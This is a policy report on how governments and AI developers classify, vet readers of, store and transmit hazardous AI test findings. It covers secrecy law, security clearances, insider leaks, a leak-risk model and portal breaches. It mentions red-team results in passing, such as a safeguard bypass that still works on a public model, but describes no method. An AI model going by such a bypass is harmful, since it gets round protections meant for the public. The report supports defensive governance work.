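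An agency could use the same approach if its own testers produced finding C and classified it. It could give the developer indicators for a biological filter and keep the protocol secret. This would be less useful when the developer made the finding, because the developer would already have the protocol.

### Publishable research, patents and free speech

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985, set a policy of leaving the products of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the funding agency should classify it, and should consider whether to do so before awarding the grant or contract. The agency may not impose other restrictions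 on publication unless a statute allows them.

A university team with a federal grant to measure how much AI helps novices would probably be doing fundamental research. If the team obtained finding C halfway through, the agency could consider classifying it, but NSDD-189 would prevent the agency from simply ordering the team to withhold an unclassified result. The directive leaves little room to restrict a result without classifying it, which is a problem when an agency wants to share the finding with uncleared public health experts. The directive does not protect a developer's internal red-teaming, because its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research.

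Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing the patent application would harm national security, even if the inventor used no public money. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. But the process begins with a patent application, and a developer would have little reason to file one for a dangerous protocol. The act could matter more to a company that used a biological design tool to create something with commercial value.

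A new law that let officials classify private AI research would face a constitutional challenge. Mark and Scher argue that using such a law to stop publication would be a classic prior restraint, a government order that blocks speech before it is published. Courts presume these orders are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would damage national security.

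Mark and Scher generally favor restrictions on dangerous AI, so their doubts about classification deserve attention. They think the First Amendment would protect AI research in universities and probably in companies, although commercial research might get less protection. They also expect it to protect text people create with a model, which would include many red-team transcripts.

The courts have not settled how this applies to software. Mark and Scher discuss the case of Daniel Bernstein, who objected in the 1990s to needing an export license before he could publish an encryption program. A district court agreed that his code was speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent.

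The government's chance of winning would depend on the finding. A judge might well block publication of a complete method for making a pandemic pathogen, but would be unlikely to do so for finding A. Officials would also have to explain the danger in court, to a judge who might find the material hard to assess.

These constitutional problems largely disappear if a person agrees to secrecy. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's approval. A developer's employees who sign a nondisclosure agreement to read classified results would have a similarly weak constitutional claim if they later published those results.

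The government can also restrict a model without classifying anything. According to the Center for American Progress, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026, which removed them from public access. Such controls do not depend on who produced the information, and they could keep a model from giving the public a dangerous answer, which classifying a document cannot do. The center, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects that officials acted without public rules.

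### What happens to the developer's copy

The confidentiality clauses in the California, New York and Illinois laws apply to the agencies that receive reports and do not stop a developer from publishing its own finding. A developer could file finding C with Cal OES and post it online the next day without breaching those clauses, although general criminal law might apply if the developer meant to help an attacker.

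The table shows what each origin means for the developer. A finding marked "yes" for classification must still meet the subject and damage conditions.

| Origin of the finding | Can US officials classify it? | Developer's copy | Can the developer publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test, no report filed | No | Unclassified company record | Yes |
| Private test, filed with a US state or the EU | Not unless a federal agency obtains it | Unclassified company record | Yes |
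| Private test, submitted to a federal agency | Arguably, for the agency's copy | Probably unclassified | Yes, unless an agreement forbids it |
| Work under a federal contract | Yes | Classified if an official classifies the results | Not if classified, and the contract may add limits |
| Test by government evaluators | Yes | Government results may be classified, but separate company tests are not | Its own results, unless an agreement forbids it |
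| Nuclear weapons data | Restricted Data from the start | Restricted Data | No |

Under the third row, an agency might classify its copy of a report and lock it in a vault while an identical file stayed on the company's ordinary network. Uncleared engineers could keep reading the company's file, and the classification would not protect it from a thief who broke into the network.

A developer can close this gap by agreeing to transfer ownership of finding C to the government, which could then classify it. The developer would also delete its own copy or move it to approved storage. But it may need to keep the transcript to repair the model, and California's five-year retention rule for redacted information could also prevent deletion.

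### Federal practice in 2026

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models." The government can easily classify this process because its own agencies are creating it.

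The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It requires appropriate confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure terms for this access. It does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The order does not mention biology. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that the framework should apply "only to models that represent a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities." A model that gave excellent help with pathogens but ordinary help with hacking would therefore not become a covered frontier model under the order's test. Agencies could build a classified biological benchmark in the same way, but this order does not direct them to.

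CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration had finished the framework by early August 2026 but had not published it. Developers do not have to release the results of a review or disclose whether they took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer with a biological finding cannot tell from public documents whether the framework offers a protected way to submit the finding, or whether taking part would limit what the developer could publish.

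CAISI's public reporting also shrank. A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported new White House restrictions on the center, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. The halt was not complete, since the center and its British counterpart posted an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. Representative Ro Khanna cited that assessment in a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) and asked the Commerce Secretary to explain why officials had blocked other reports.

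The halt appeared complete by November. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, described the center's informal reporting line to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Their account does not establish that the White House has changed any results.

A report that the center withholds under an instruction to stop publishing remains unclassified unless an authorized official classifies it. Until then, the rules on clearances and approved storage do not protect it, even though the public can no longer read it.

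### The argument over secret testing

The security case for a classified benchmark is strong when an adversary could learn from the test itself. Merve Hickok acknowledges that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. But Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that Executive Order 14409 requires no unclassified summary for Congress and that outsiders cannot learn what the threshold is or how consistently officials apply it. Developers whose staff lack clearances may not learn the results either, so after a biological test, the engineers who need to fix a model might never find out exactly what it did wrong.

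Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepts that the NSA has a role in protecting critical systems. In a letter dated 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the administration to let CAISI keep working with the agency and publish its research "to the extent possible." He argued that open findings help other researchers, and said CAISI's published work on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

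Other critics worry about political influence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. But in the same story, the AP also reported hope that a closer connection to the president could bring the federal center more prominence and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

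Budd's request would allow a good deal of secrecy. CAISI could publish a model's general risk level while restricting hazardous prompts and answers, much as the GAO did with its covert tests. The case for withholding everything is weaker, because most of a public report would not help an attacker.

The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about mistakes. The NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch an error. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared government officials would still make the final decision. This would add time and cost, but it seems a sensible way to check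 a classified test without publishing it.

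## Choosing and vetting the people who read it

When outsiders check a classified test, more people read the results, and each of them needs permission. Classification has a detailed procedure for granting that permission, while the laws on confidential filings mostly let the receiving agency choose who reads the report.

### Getting access to classified information

Nobody can apply for an American security clearance on their own. A federal agency has to sponsor the person and makes the final decision, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). A biologist at an AI company therefore can't get a clearance just in case a test produces something classified.

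The candidate fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, past homes and jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators check the answers against official records and speak to employers and references. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the candidate at length and talk to neighbors and coworkers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) performs about 95% of the government's background investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025).

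An official called an adjudicator then decides the case by applying 13 guidelines. *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (Jones, 2026) lists them, including foreign influence, financial problems, criminal conduct and the person's record of handling protected information. The adjudicator considers the whole person, so an old offense may matter less than a recent one. The guidelines seem best suited to finding people who are careless or could be bribed or blackmailed. They are probably less good at finding someone with a clean record who later decides that the public ought to see a document.

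The process is slow. In the first three months of 2026, the fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took an average of 148 days from start to finish, against a target of 75. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform. If an agency had sponsored an engineer in March to help with finding C, new technical output about a pathogen, the engineer might have been able to read it in August.

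Christensen (2016), in *Security Clearance Process*, explains that a clearance makes a person eligible for access to classified material but does not grant it. The person must also sign the nondisclosure agreement, which continues to bind them after they leave the job, and an official must decide that they need to know the information. For example, a cleared specialist in Russian submarines may not open a file on viruses unless their work requires it.

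The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five or ten years. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which automated checks of public and government records produce alerts about events such as arrests. DCSA stopped offering the old reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Investigators still have to follow up on serious alerts, and they are falling behind. DCSA's inventory of these cases grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). Alerts also depend on the person doing something that leaves a record, and an employee who quietly copies a protocol may have no debts, arrests or unusual travel.

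For especially sensitive material, the government creates compartments that only named people may enter. Sensitive Compartmented Information covers intelligence sources and methods, while special access programs cover particularly sensitive projects. The Congressional Research Service notes that both have higher standards for eligibility and investigation than other information at the same classification level. Executive Order 13526 lets only a few senior officials create special access programs and requires them to keep the number of regular readers reasonably small. If officials could classify finding C, they might put it in such a program and admit perhaps two dozen biologists, model testers and intelligence analysts. A compartment can also hide a danger from people who could have helped, such as a vaccine researcher who can't ask to join because she doesn't know the program exists.

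### How many people hold clearances

The latest government-wide count of cleared people comes from the *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances. On 1 October 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information, and 2,949,756 of them had access. The rest had passed the investigation in case they needed access later. About 1.38 million people were eligible for Top Secret. The trade publication ClearanceJobs describes 2019 as the last year for which ODNI released such a report.

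A newer total might not be much more reliable. GAO examined 28 statistics that seven agencies supplied on the cleared population for one quarter of 2024, and found 14 inaccurate and 10 incomplete. Five of the seven agencies entered different numbers in two fields that should have matched.

So many people hold clearances that a Secret or Top Secret marking does fairly little by itself to limit who might read a pathogen report. Most of the restriction has to come from need-to-know and compartments, which depend on the judgment of whoever controls the file. An official can follow the clearance rules and still lose much of their benefit by adding a whole department to the distribution list for convenience.

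### Who reads a confidential filing

California's SB 53 limits access to internal-use reports to Cal OES staff with "a specific need to know." The act, as reproduced in AGORA, does not define that phrase, name an official to apply it, or require Cal OES to investigate the people it selects. A manager could comply by choosing five employees whose duties involve AI risk, even if nobody had checked their finances or foreign contacts.

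Cal OES could set stricter rules itself. The office helps run the state's threat assessment center, so some of its staff probably already hold federal clearances for counterterrorism work, and it could send biological reports only to them. But a developer can't assume from the statute that it will. Incident reports may also go to the Legislature, the Governor, federal officials and other state agencies, and SB 53 sets no vetting standard for those readers either.

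A reader at a federal agency may have undergone serious vetting without holding a clearance. The government designates some jobs as public trust positions, in which an employee who abused the position could damage confidence in the government but would not affect national security. ClearanceJobs' *Customer Experience Takes Central Stage in Security Clearance Reform* (2026) notes that many federal employees and contractors who handle sensitive systems or citizens' data never hold a clearance. The new investigation standards described by GAO put high-risk public trust jobs in the same tier as Top Secret clearances, and moderate-risk ones in the same tier as Secret clearances. An agency like CAISI could therefore investigate the readers of a confidential filing about as thoroughly as it would people for classified work, if it gave their jobs the right risk level.

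Monitoring after hiring is weaker for these employees. The Performance Accountability Council had expected agencies to enroll all staff in non-sensitive public trust positions in continuous vetting by September 2025, but by mid-2026 they had enrolled 54%, up from 35% a quarter earlier. Employees may also start work before vetting ends, after a preliminary check of forms, fingerprints and the most useful records. The council estimates that about 80% of people in vetting can start early, though only about half of agencies supplied data. An agency that receives hazardous biological findings should withhold them from new employees until the full investigation is complete.

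The European Union also uses outside contractors. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organization, announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop tests of biological threats. It belongs to a consortium led by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, with SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as the other members. Over three years, SecureBio will adapt existing tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones, compare models with human experts, and build the software for running evaluations.

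This work could give the contractors hazardous findings of their own, since they will see how models answer difficult biological questions. It is less clear whether they will also read the confidential reports that developers send to the AI Office. The announcement contains no information about vetting. Article 78 of the AI Act extends its duty of confidentiality to anyone involved in applying the law, which should include contractors, but this duty is not a way to screen out people who are likely to break it.

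SecureBio also has a contract with CAISI. Few people know enough about both virology and language models to do this testing, so governments will often hire the same ones. A scientist who learns something classified while working for the US government cannot use it in a European test, even if leaving it out makes the test worse.

### Four insiders who leaked

Vetting has failed under both regimes. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance while working as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii. As a systems administrator, he could reach files far outside his duties, and in 2013 he gave journalists a huge collection of documents about American surveillance. A government review later found that the private firm that reinvestigated him in 2011 had not verified his account of an earlier security violation. The NSA learned how much he had taken only after newspapers began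 to publish.

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. The job gave him a Top Secret clearance and access to compartmented intelligence, which he posted to friends on the chat service Discord. He got the clearance even though his high school had suspended him in 2018 after a classmate reported remarks about weapons and violence, and local police had refused him a firearms permit over the incident. In September 2022, colleagues caught him taking notes on intelligence, and his supervisors told him to stop but did not properly report him. The Air Force inspector general also criticized the unit for inviting technical staff to intelligence briefings they didn't need, which made it harder to question his interest.

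The two other cases involve records that resemble AI filings more closely. Tax returns and banks' suspicious activity reports are unclassified, people or companies must file them, and federal law forbids officials to release them. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the Internal Revenue Service who could search its taxpayer databases, gave Donald Trump's tax returns to *The New York Times* and later gave the records of thousands of other wealthy people to ProPublica. Prosecutors said he had sought the job to get Trump's returns. A background investigation covers mainly past conduct, so it would have been unlikely to uncover such a plan unless he had told someone.

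Natalie Edwards was a senior adviser at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports. She sent a large number of these reports to a BuzzFeed News reporter, although she was not known to be working on the matters they concerned. Edwards described herself as a whistleblower and had complained about conduct at the Treasury before her arrest. Her grievance arose from the job, so vetting before she started could not have found it. A manager who knew about the dispute might have reviewed her access, but would have had to avoid punishing her for a legitimate complaint.

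| Insider | Material | Time from first leak or theft to detection | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Classified surveillance documents | Nearly a year | None: he lives in Russia and has not stood trial |
| Teixeira | Classified military intelligence | About 14 months | 15 years |
| Littlejohn | Confidential tax records | Nearly two years, when the *Times* published | 5 years |
| Edwards | Confidential bank reports | About a year | 6 months |

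The sentences differ partly because prosecutors used different statutes. The detection times are more alike, and all are long enough for a hazardous protocol to spread widely. They also come from leaks that reached the press or a chat group, where somebody was bound to notice eventually. An insider who sold finding C to one buyer might never be detected.

The four cases show how much harm broad access can do. Each insider could open a large store of records, most of them unrelated to their current task. Two of the insiders maintained or administered computer systems, and managers can easily forget such staff when they count a document's readers. If 12 biologists may read a pathogen file but 40 administrators can open the server, the file has 52 potential readers. The cases cannot show which regime leaks more often, because the number of people with access differed enormously and nobody knows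 how many leaks went unnoticed.

### How the number of readers affects the risk

A simple model helps to compare a short list of readers with a long one. David Robert Grimes, a researcher at the University of Oxford, developed it to estimate how long large conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that one leak is enough to expose the secret and that each person has the same small chance of leaking each year. For a constant number of people, the chance of at least one leak is:

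L = 1 - exp(-t(1 - (1 - p)^N))

Here N is the number of readers, t is the number of years and p is each reader's yearly chance of leaking, whether on purpose or by mistake. The chance that nobody leaks in a given year is (1 - p)^N, so the chance that somebody does is 1 - (1 - p)^N. Grimes treats that chance as the average number of leaks per year. The exponential then gives the chance of no leaks over t years, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one.

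Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed: the NSA surveillance program PRISM, which Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the smallest p consistent with that. PRISM gave the lowest value, 4.09 x 10^-6, or about four leaks a year for every million people. Tuskegee gave 4.20 x 10^-6, and the FBI case gave 2.45 x 10^-4, about 60 times the PRISM figure.

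Suppose one agency lets 30 people read finding C, while another puts it on a system that 5,000 people can search. These numbers are illustrative, but 5,000 is reasonable for a shared government database, since the Treasury bureau where Edwards worked gives more than 10,000 users access to bank reports. The table shows the chance of a leak within five years.

| Yearly chance of a leak per reader | 30 readers | 5,000 readers |
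|---|---|---|
| 4.09 x 10^-6, from PRISM | 0.06% | 9.6% |
| 2.45 x 10^-4, from the FBI case | 3.6% | 97% |

With the PRISM value of p, each of the 30 readers would have to be about 167 times as likely to leak as each of the 5,000 for the two groups to have the same risk. That is almost exactly the ratio of 5,000 to 30, so the comparison doesn't depend much on Grimes's estimate of p, as long as p is small. Even if vetting makes a person a tenth as likely to leak, 30 unvetted readers would still be much safer than 5,000 cleared ones.

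The absolute percentages are far less reliable. Grimes used all 30,000 NSA staff as the number of people who knew about PRISM, although he acknowledged that far fewer probably did. If the true number was 3,000, p would be about ten times higher. He chose large numbers to give the conspirators the best possible odds, but he also took his cases only from secrets that came out, which raises the estimate. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique, calls the study seriously flawed and points out that it is hard to know how many conspiracies succeed. A critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values Grimes put into the model "completely unsupportable."

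People might also leak a pathogen file for different reasons than in the three cases. Snowden and the other two insiders thought they were exposing wrongdoing. Few people would feel bound by conscience to publish a method for making a virus, though an employee might well reveal that a company had hidden a dangerous test result. But a foreign weapons program could pay a lot for a protocol, and a secret sale would never appear in data on public exposures. It is unclear whether these differences make p higher or lower for finding C.

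Grimes later corrected the mathematics. The original formula works when the number of people stays constant, as it does in the table, but he had also used it for groups that shrank over time. Some of his curves then showed the total chance of a leak falling as conspirators died, which is impossible, because a leak that has already happened can't be undone. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaces the simple multiplication by t with a sum over time, or more exactly an integral:

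L = 1 - exp(-∫(1 - (1 - p)^N(t)) dt), with the integral running from 0 to t

This version is useful for an agency because lists of readers tend to grow. If the agency starts with 30 readers and adds 30 at the start of each later year, it has 150 by the fifth year. With the PRISM value, the five-year risk rises from 0.06% to about 0.18%. Taking someone off the list doesn't necessarily reduce N, since a person who has read a short protocol may remember it or have kept notes.

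The model also assumes that readers leak independently, and a dispute that angers a whole team would break that assumption. It leaves out theft by outsiders. A hacker who breaks into the server needs no help from any reader, so a short list offers little protection if the storage is poorly secured. The model can't represent an adversary who studies the 30 names and tries to recruit the most vulnerable person. Vetting is more useful against that approach, because investigators look for the debts and foreign ties that a recruiter would exploit.

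An agency that cannot get clearances for its staff can still do much to protect hazardous findings by limiting how many people read them. SB 53's need-to-know rule could do this for internal-use reports if Cal OES applied it strictly. Even when staff are cleared, sharing reports too widely can easily undo the protection that clearances provide.

### Developers without clearances

The main practical objection to requiring clearances is that they shut out the people who must repair the model. Most employees of AI companies have no clearance. With rare exceptions, only American citizens can get one, and many of the researchers who build these systems are foreign nationals. Even an eligible engineer needs a government sponsor and may wait months for approval.

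This is most serious for finding B, a safeguard bypass that still works on a public model. If government testers discovered the bypass and an official classified it, the company's safety engineers could not read the details, and the public model would stay vulnerable to anyone else who found it. Anthropic's automated attack system needed only a day or two to find attacks as good as the best human ones, so waiting 148 days for a clearance could be worse than showing the bypass to an uncleared engineer the same day.

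A small repair team at each major developer could get security clearances before anyone needs it. Companies with defense contracts may already have suitable employees. But a cleared engineer would have trouble repairing the model alone, because colleagues normally review code changes and a filter's training examples can reveal what it is supposed to block. The engineer would have to hide the reason for a change from the reviewers or find reviewers with clearances. The engineer might also know little about the part of the system that failed.

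Officials can also write an unclassified version for the engineers. The National Nuclear Security Administration's list of warning signs for Anthropic was close to this. Such a list works well for training a filter to recognize a dangerous subject, but less well for fixing a bypass, because engineers usually need the exact prompts to reproduce the failure and confirm their fix. An agency could give them the prompts and withhold the biological part of the answer, if the two can be separated.

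In an emergency, Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head share classified information with people who have no clearance, when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The agency must share as little as possible with as few people as possible, and the information remains classified. A working bypass that had already helped someone prepare an attack would probably qualify, but one that testers had found in a routine evaluation might not, because the threat would be harder to call imminent.

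The objection is weaker against restricting finding C. Engineers can train a model to refuse questions about a family of pathogens without knowing whether a particular protocol would work. The biologist who confirms the protocol needs to see it, and so does someone who can check that the repaired model no longer produces it, but that could be just a few people. If the developer made the finding, some of its staff have already read it and can continue the repair.

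Vetting those employees is largely up to the company. It can keep a list of names, check references and criminal records, and require a separate agreement before anyone opens the file. Unlike the government in a clearance investigation, it can't ask intelligence agencies whether a foreign service has contacted an employee. Company screening can also fall short, as it did at many of the vendors that supplied Anthropic's contractors. None of the three state laws sets a vetting standard for these employees, so an agency that wants one will have to put it in its agreement with the company.

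## Storing and sending the finding

Suppose a tester at an AI company gets finding C, new technical output about a pathogen, on a Monday. The test software writes the transcript to a log, and the backup system copies the log overnight. The tester pastes part of the transcript into a message to a colleague, who sends it to an outside biologist to check. On Thursday a company lawyer writes a report and uploads it to a government portal. An official downloads the report and emails it to two specialists, one of them at another agency. By Friday there are at least nine copies, and a thief would need to steal only the least protected one.

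### Who has to protect each copy

The table follows the finding from the developer to its later readers. The middle column assumes that an official has classified the finding and that the classification covers the copy in question. It often won't cover the developer's copy.

| Where the copy sits | If it is classified | If it is a confidential filing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Approved storage at a cleared facility | The company's own policy |
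| Outside evaluator | Same as for the developer | The contract with the developer, or federal standards if the evaluator holds the data for a US agency |
| Filing portal | None on the internet: a separate network or a courier | General government security rules, with little published detail |
| Receiving agency | Approved safe, room or network | US federal rules for sensitive data, a state duty of care for internal-use reports, or the European Commission's security rules |
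| Later recipients | Same rules as for the first agency | The recipient's own rules, plus any terms the sender adds |

The rules for a confidential filing are weakest in the first two rows. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights, but it sets no standard for storing test records. The European Code of Practice also focuses on protecting models. An outside evaluator must provide whatever security its contract with the developer requires, so a two-person consultancy could keep hazardous transcripts on a laptop without breaking any rule about AI.

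### Storing and moving classified material

Federal regulations set out how to store classified documents. A Secret document must go in a safe or vault that meets government specifications. A Top Secret document in a safe needs an additional control, such as a guard who checks the safe every two hours or an alarm that brings someone within 15 minutes. Intelligence in special compartments must stay in an accredited room. Inspectors have approved the room's walls, doors, alarms and soundproofing, and people leave their phones outside.

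Classified files belong on separate networks. The Defense Department's SIPRNet carries material up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. Neither connects directly to the public internet. Data sent over cables or airwaves that the government doesn't control needs NSA-approved encryption. Paper copies travel in two opaque layers of wrapping. A Secret document can go by registered mail within the United States, but a Top Secret one has to go by courier or be handed over in person.

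A company needs a facility clearance and government approval of its storage to keep classified files on its own premises. Few AI companies could quickly meet these requirements and keep working with a biological finding. Engineers would need computers accredited for classified material to train a filter on a classified transcript, and a developer's main computing clusters probably aren't accredited.

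These rules also take effect too late for many findings, because a report may pass through ordinary email before any official sees it. If an agency then classifies its copy, officials call the result a spill, and the agency's technicians have to find and remove the file from every unclassified government system it reached. A developer could avoid a spill by telling the agency only that it has something sensitive and asking a cleared official to come and read it. The official could carry a copy back on an encrypted drive if the agency needed one.

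### Rules for sensitive data that nobody has classified

American agencies hold much information that is sensitive but not classified, including companies' trade secrets and details of security at chemical plants. The government calls it controlled unclassified information, or CUI. Agencies protect CUI on their own systems with security controls from a catalog written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When an agency shares CUI with a contractor or a university, it normally requires the recipient to follow a shorter standard, NIST SP 800-171.

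The 2024 revision of SP 800-171 has 97 requirements, including limiting access to authorized users, asking for more than a password at login, encrypting the data, recording what users do and checking software for flaws. This is decent protection against ordinary criminals. NIST wrote a supplement, SP 800-172, for data that a foreign intelligence service is likely to pursue, but an agency has to ask for it specifically. An agency that gave finding C to an outside biologist under SP 800-171 alone would be choosing the lower level of protection.

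The federal definition of CUI excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems and that did not come from the government or arise from work for it. Finding C could therefore become CUI when it reached CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, while the developer's original remained outside the CUI rules. Those rules also don't cover state agencies unless they hold federal data under an agreement. Cal OES, the California emergency office that receives SB 53 reports, wouldn't have to follow SP 800-171 just because a report describes a pathogen.

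Article 78 of the EU's AI Act gives authorities a general cybersecurity duty. It also lets them request only strictly necessary data and requires them to delete the data once they no longer need it. The deletion rule is valuable because deleted data can't be stolen, but the article doesn't define adequate security.

The Commission's internal rules are more specific and include a category called sensitive non-classified information, which officials may release only to people who need to know it. The department in charge of security can approve a marking and handling instructions for such documents. Staff may still handle this information on ordinary office systems with suitable protection. The Commission has separate classified levels, with approved networks, for information whose disclosure would harm the interests of the EU or its member states.

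### What Cal OES has published about its portal

Cal OES accepts SB 53 reports through a web portal, which it introduces on the state cybersecurity center's page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office describes the portal as "secure" and says that developers and members of the public can use it to submit reports confidentially. It does not name a security standard or say who hosts the portal or how long filings stay there. Leaving out some of these details is sensible, because a detailed description of the defenses could help an attacker. But naming an independent standard could help developers judge the portal while telling an attacker little.

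SB 53 requires one mechanism for incident reports, which the public can also submit, and another for internal-use summaries, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website. Cal OES directs developers and the public to the same portal for both. The systems behind the portal may be separate. If they aren't, the software that stores developers' summaries also accepts submissions from anyone, which gives attackers more opportunities than a system open only to registered companies.

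The office could reassure developers without revealing much by naming the standard it follows and the date of the last outside test. Until it does, developers have good reason to keep hazardous detail out of the portal, and SB 53 allows this because it requires only a summary.

### Break-ins at confidential systems

Five cases show how government systems that held confidential records have failed. The last row concerns classified material.

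| System | What was at risk | Period of access | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC filing system | Company results before publication | 2016 | Staff found a software flaw in 2016, and learned about possible illegal trading in August 2017 |
| European Medicines Agency | Vaccine documents | Late 2020 | Reportedly, an account that logged in at odd hours |
| CISA chemical-security tool | Plants' hazards and security plans | 23 to 26 January 2024 | CISA noticed suspicious activity on 26 January |
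| US federal courts | Sealed court files | Reportedly years, until 2025 | Not publicly explained |
| BioWatch website | Biodefense data | Exposed for over a decade, with no confirmed theft | A security manager's warning in 2016 |
| NSA hacking tools | Classified software | Unknown | The people who had them posted samples in August 2016 |

The chemical-security tool is the closest parallel to an AI filing. American law required chemical plants to report their hazards through it and restricted what the government could release. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the tool, says in its *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* that the contents included the quantities of dangerous chemicals at each site, how the plant stored them, the weaknesses in its security and its plans for fixing them.

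An intruder got into a device that connected the tool to the internet and returned several times over two days. CISA took the system offline as soon as it noticed, and found no evidence that the intruder had gone beyond that device or removed any data. CISA had encrypted the filings and kept the keys beyond the intruder's access, so a stolen file would probably have been unreadable.

CISA still couldn't rule out that the intruder had seen something. It did not officially tell the plants this until 20 June, nearly five months after the intrusion (CISA, 2024). Agency officials had been confirming the breach to journalists since March, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*. CISA had never collected addresses for the plant workers whose names it had checked for terrorist ties, so it asked the plants to tell them.

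The program's legal authority had lapsed in July 2023, but its records were still on the system six months later, so a three-day intrusion put more than seven years of personal records at risk. How much an intruder can find depends on how quickly filings arrive and how long they stay. A portal that receives 40 filings a year and keeps each for five years holds about 200. If staff instead move each filing to an offline computer within a day, the portal holds 0.1 filings on average, and an intruder who gets in on a random day will usually find none.

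Emptying the portal helps much less if the intruder stays, because they can copy each new document on the day it arrives. American federal courts file and manage cases in a nationwide electronic system that holds mostly public documents but also some sealed ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)* traces breaches of this system back to at least 2020. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (2025) cites a person who said the 2025 attack targeted weaknesses similar to those in the 2020 one. Its later report, *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files*, describes years of access to sealed records, though it was unclear when the hackers had first got in or when the courts had found out.

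The judiciary announced stronger protections in U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025), and some courts went back to paper. On 24 July 2025, the Southern District of Florida ordered lawyers to file sealed criminal documents as hard copies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases*. In September, more than 20 courts issued orders that still let lawyers file sealed documents electronically but stopped anyone from viewing them that way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). After the 2020 attack, the judiciary had already told courts to keep their most sensitive filings on stand-alone computers. These measures resemble the rules for classified documents, though the courts adopted them only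 after losing files.

A portal can also receive documents that it can't decrypt. The agency publishes an encryption key and keeps the matching decryption key on a computer with no internet connection. The developer encrypts the finding before uploading it. Even an intruder with years of access to the portal would collect only encrypted text, unless they also replaced the published key with their own. A developer can guard against that by confirming the key with an official by phone. Encrypting submissions this way costs the agency little and seems the most useful improvement for an office that can't get a classified network.

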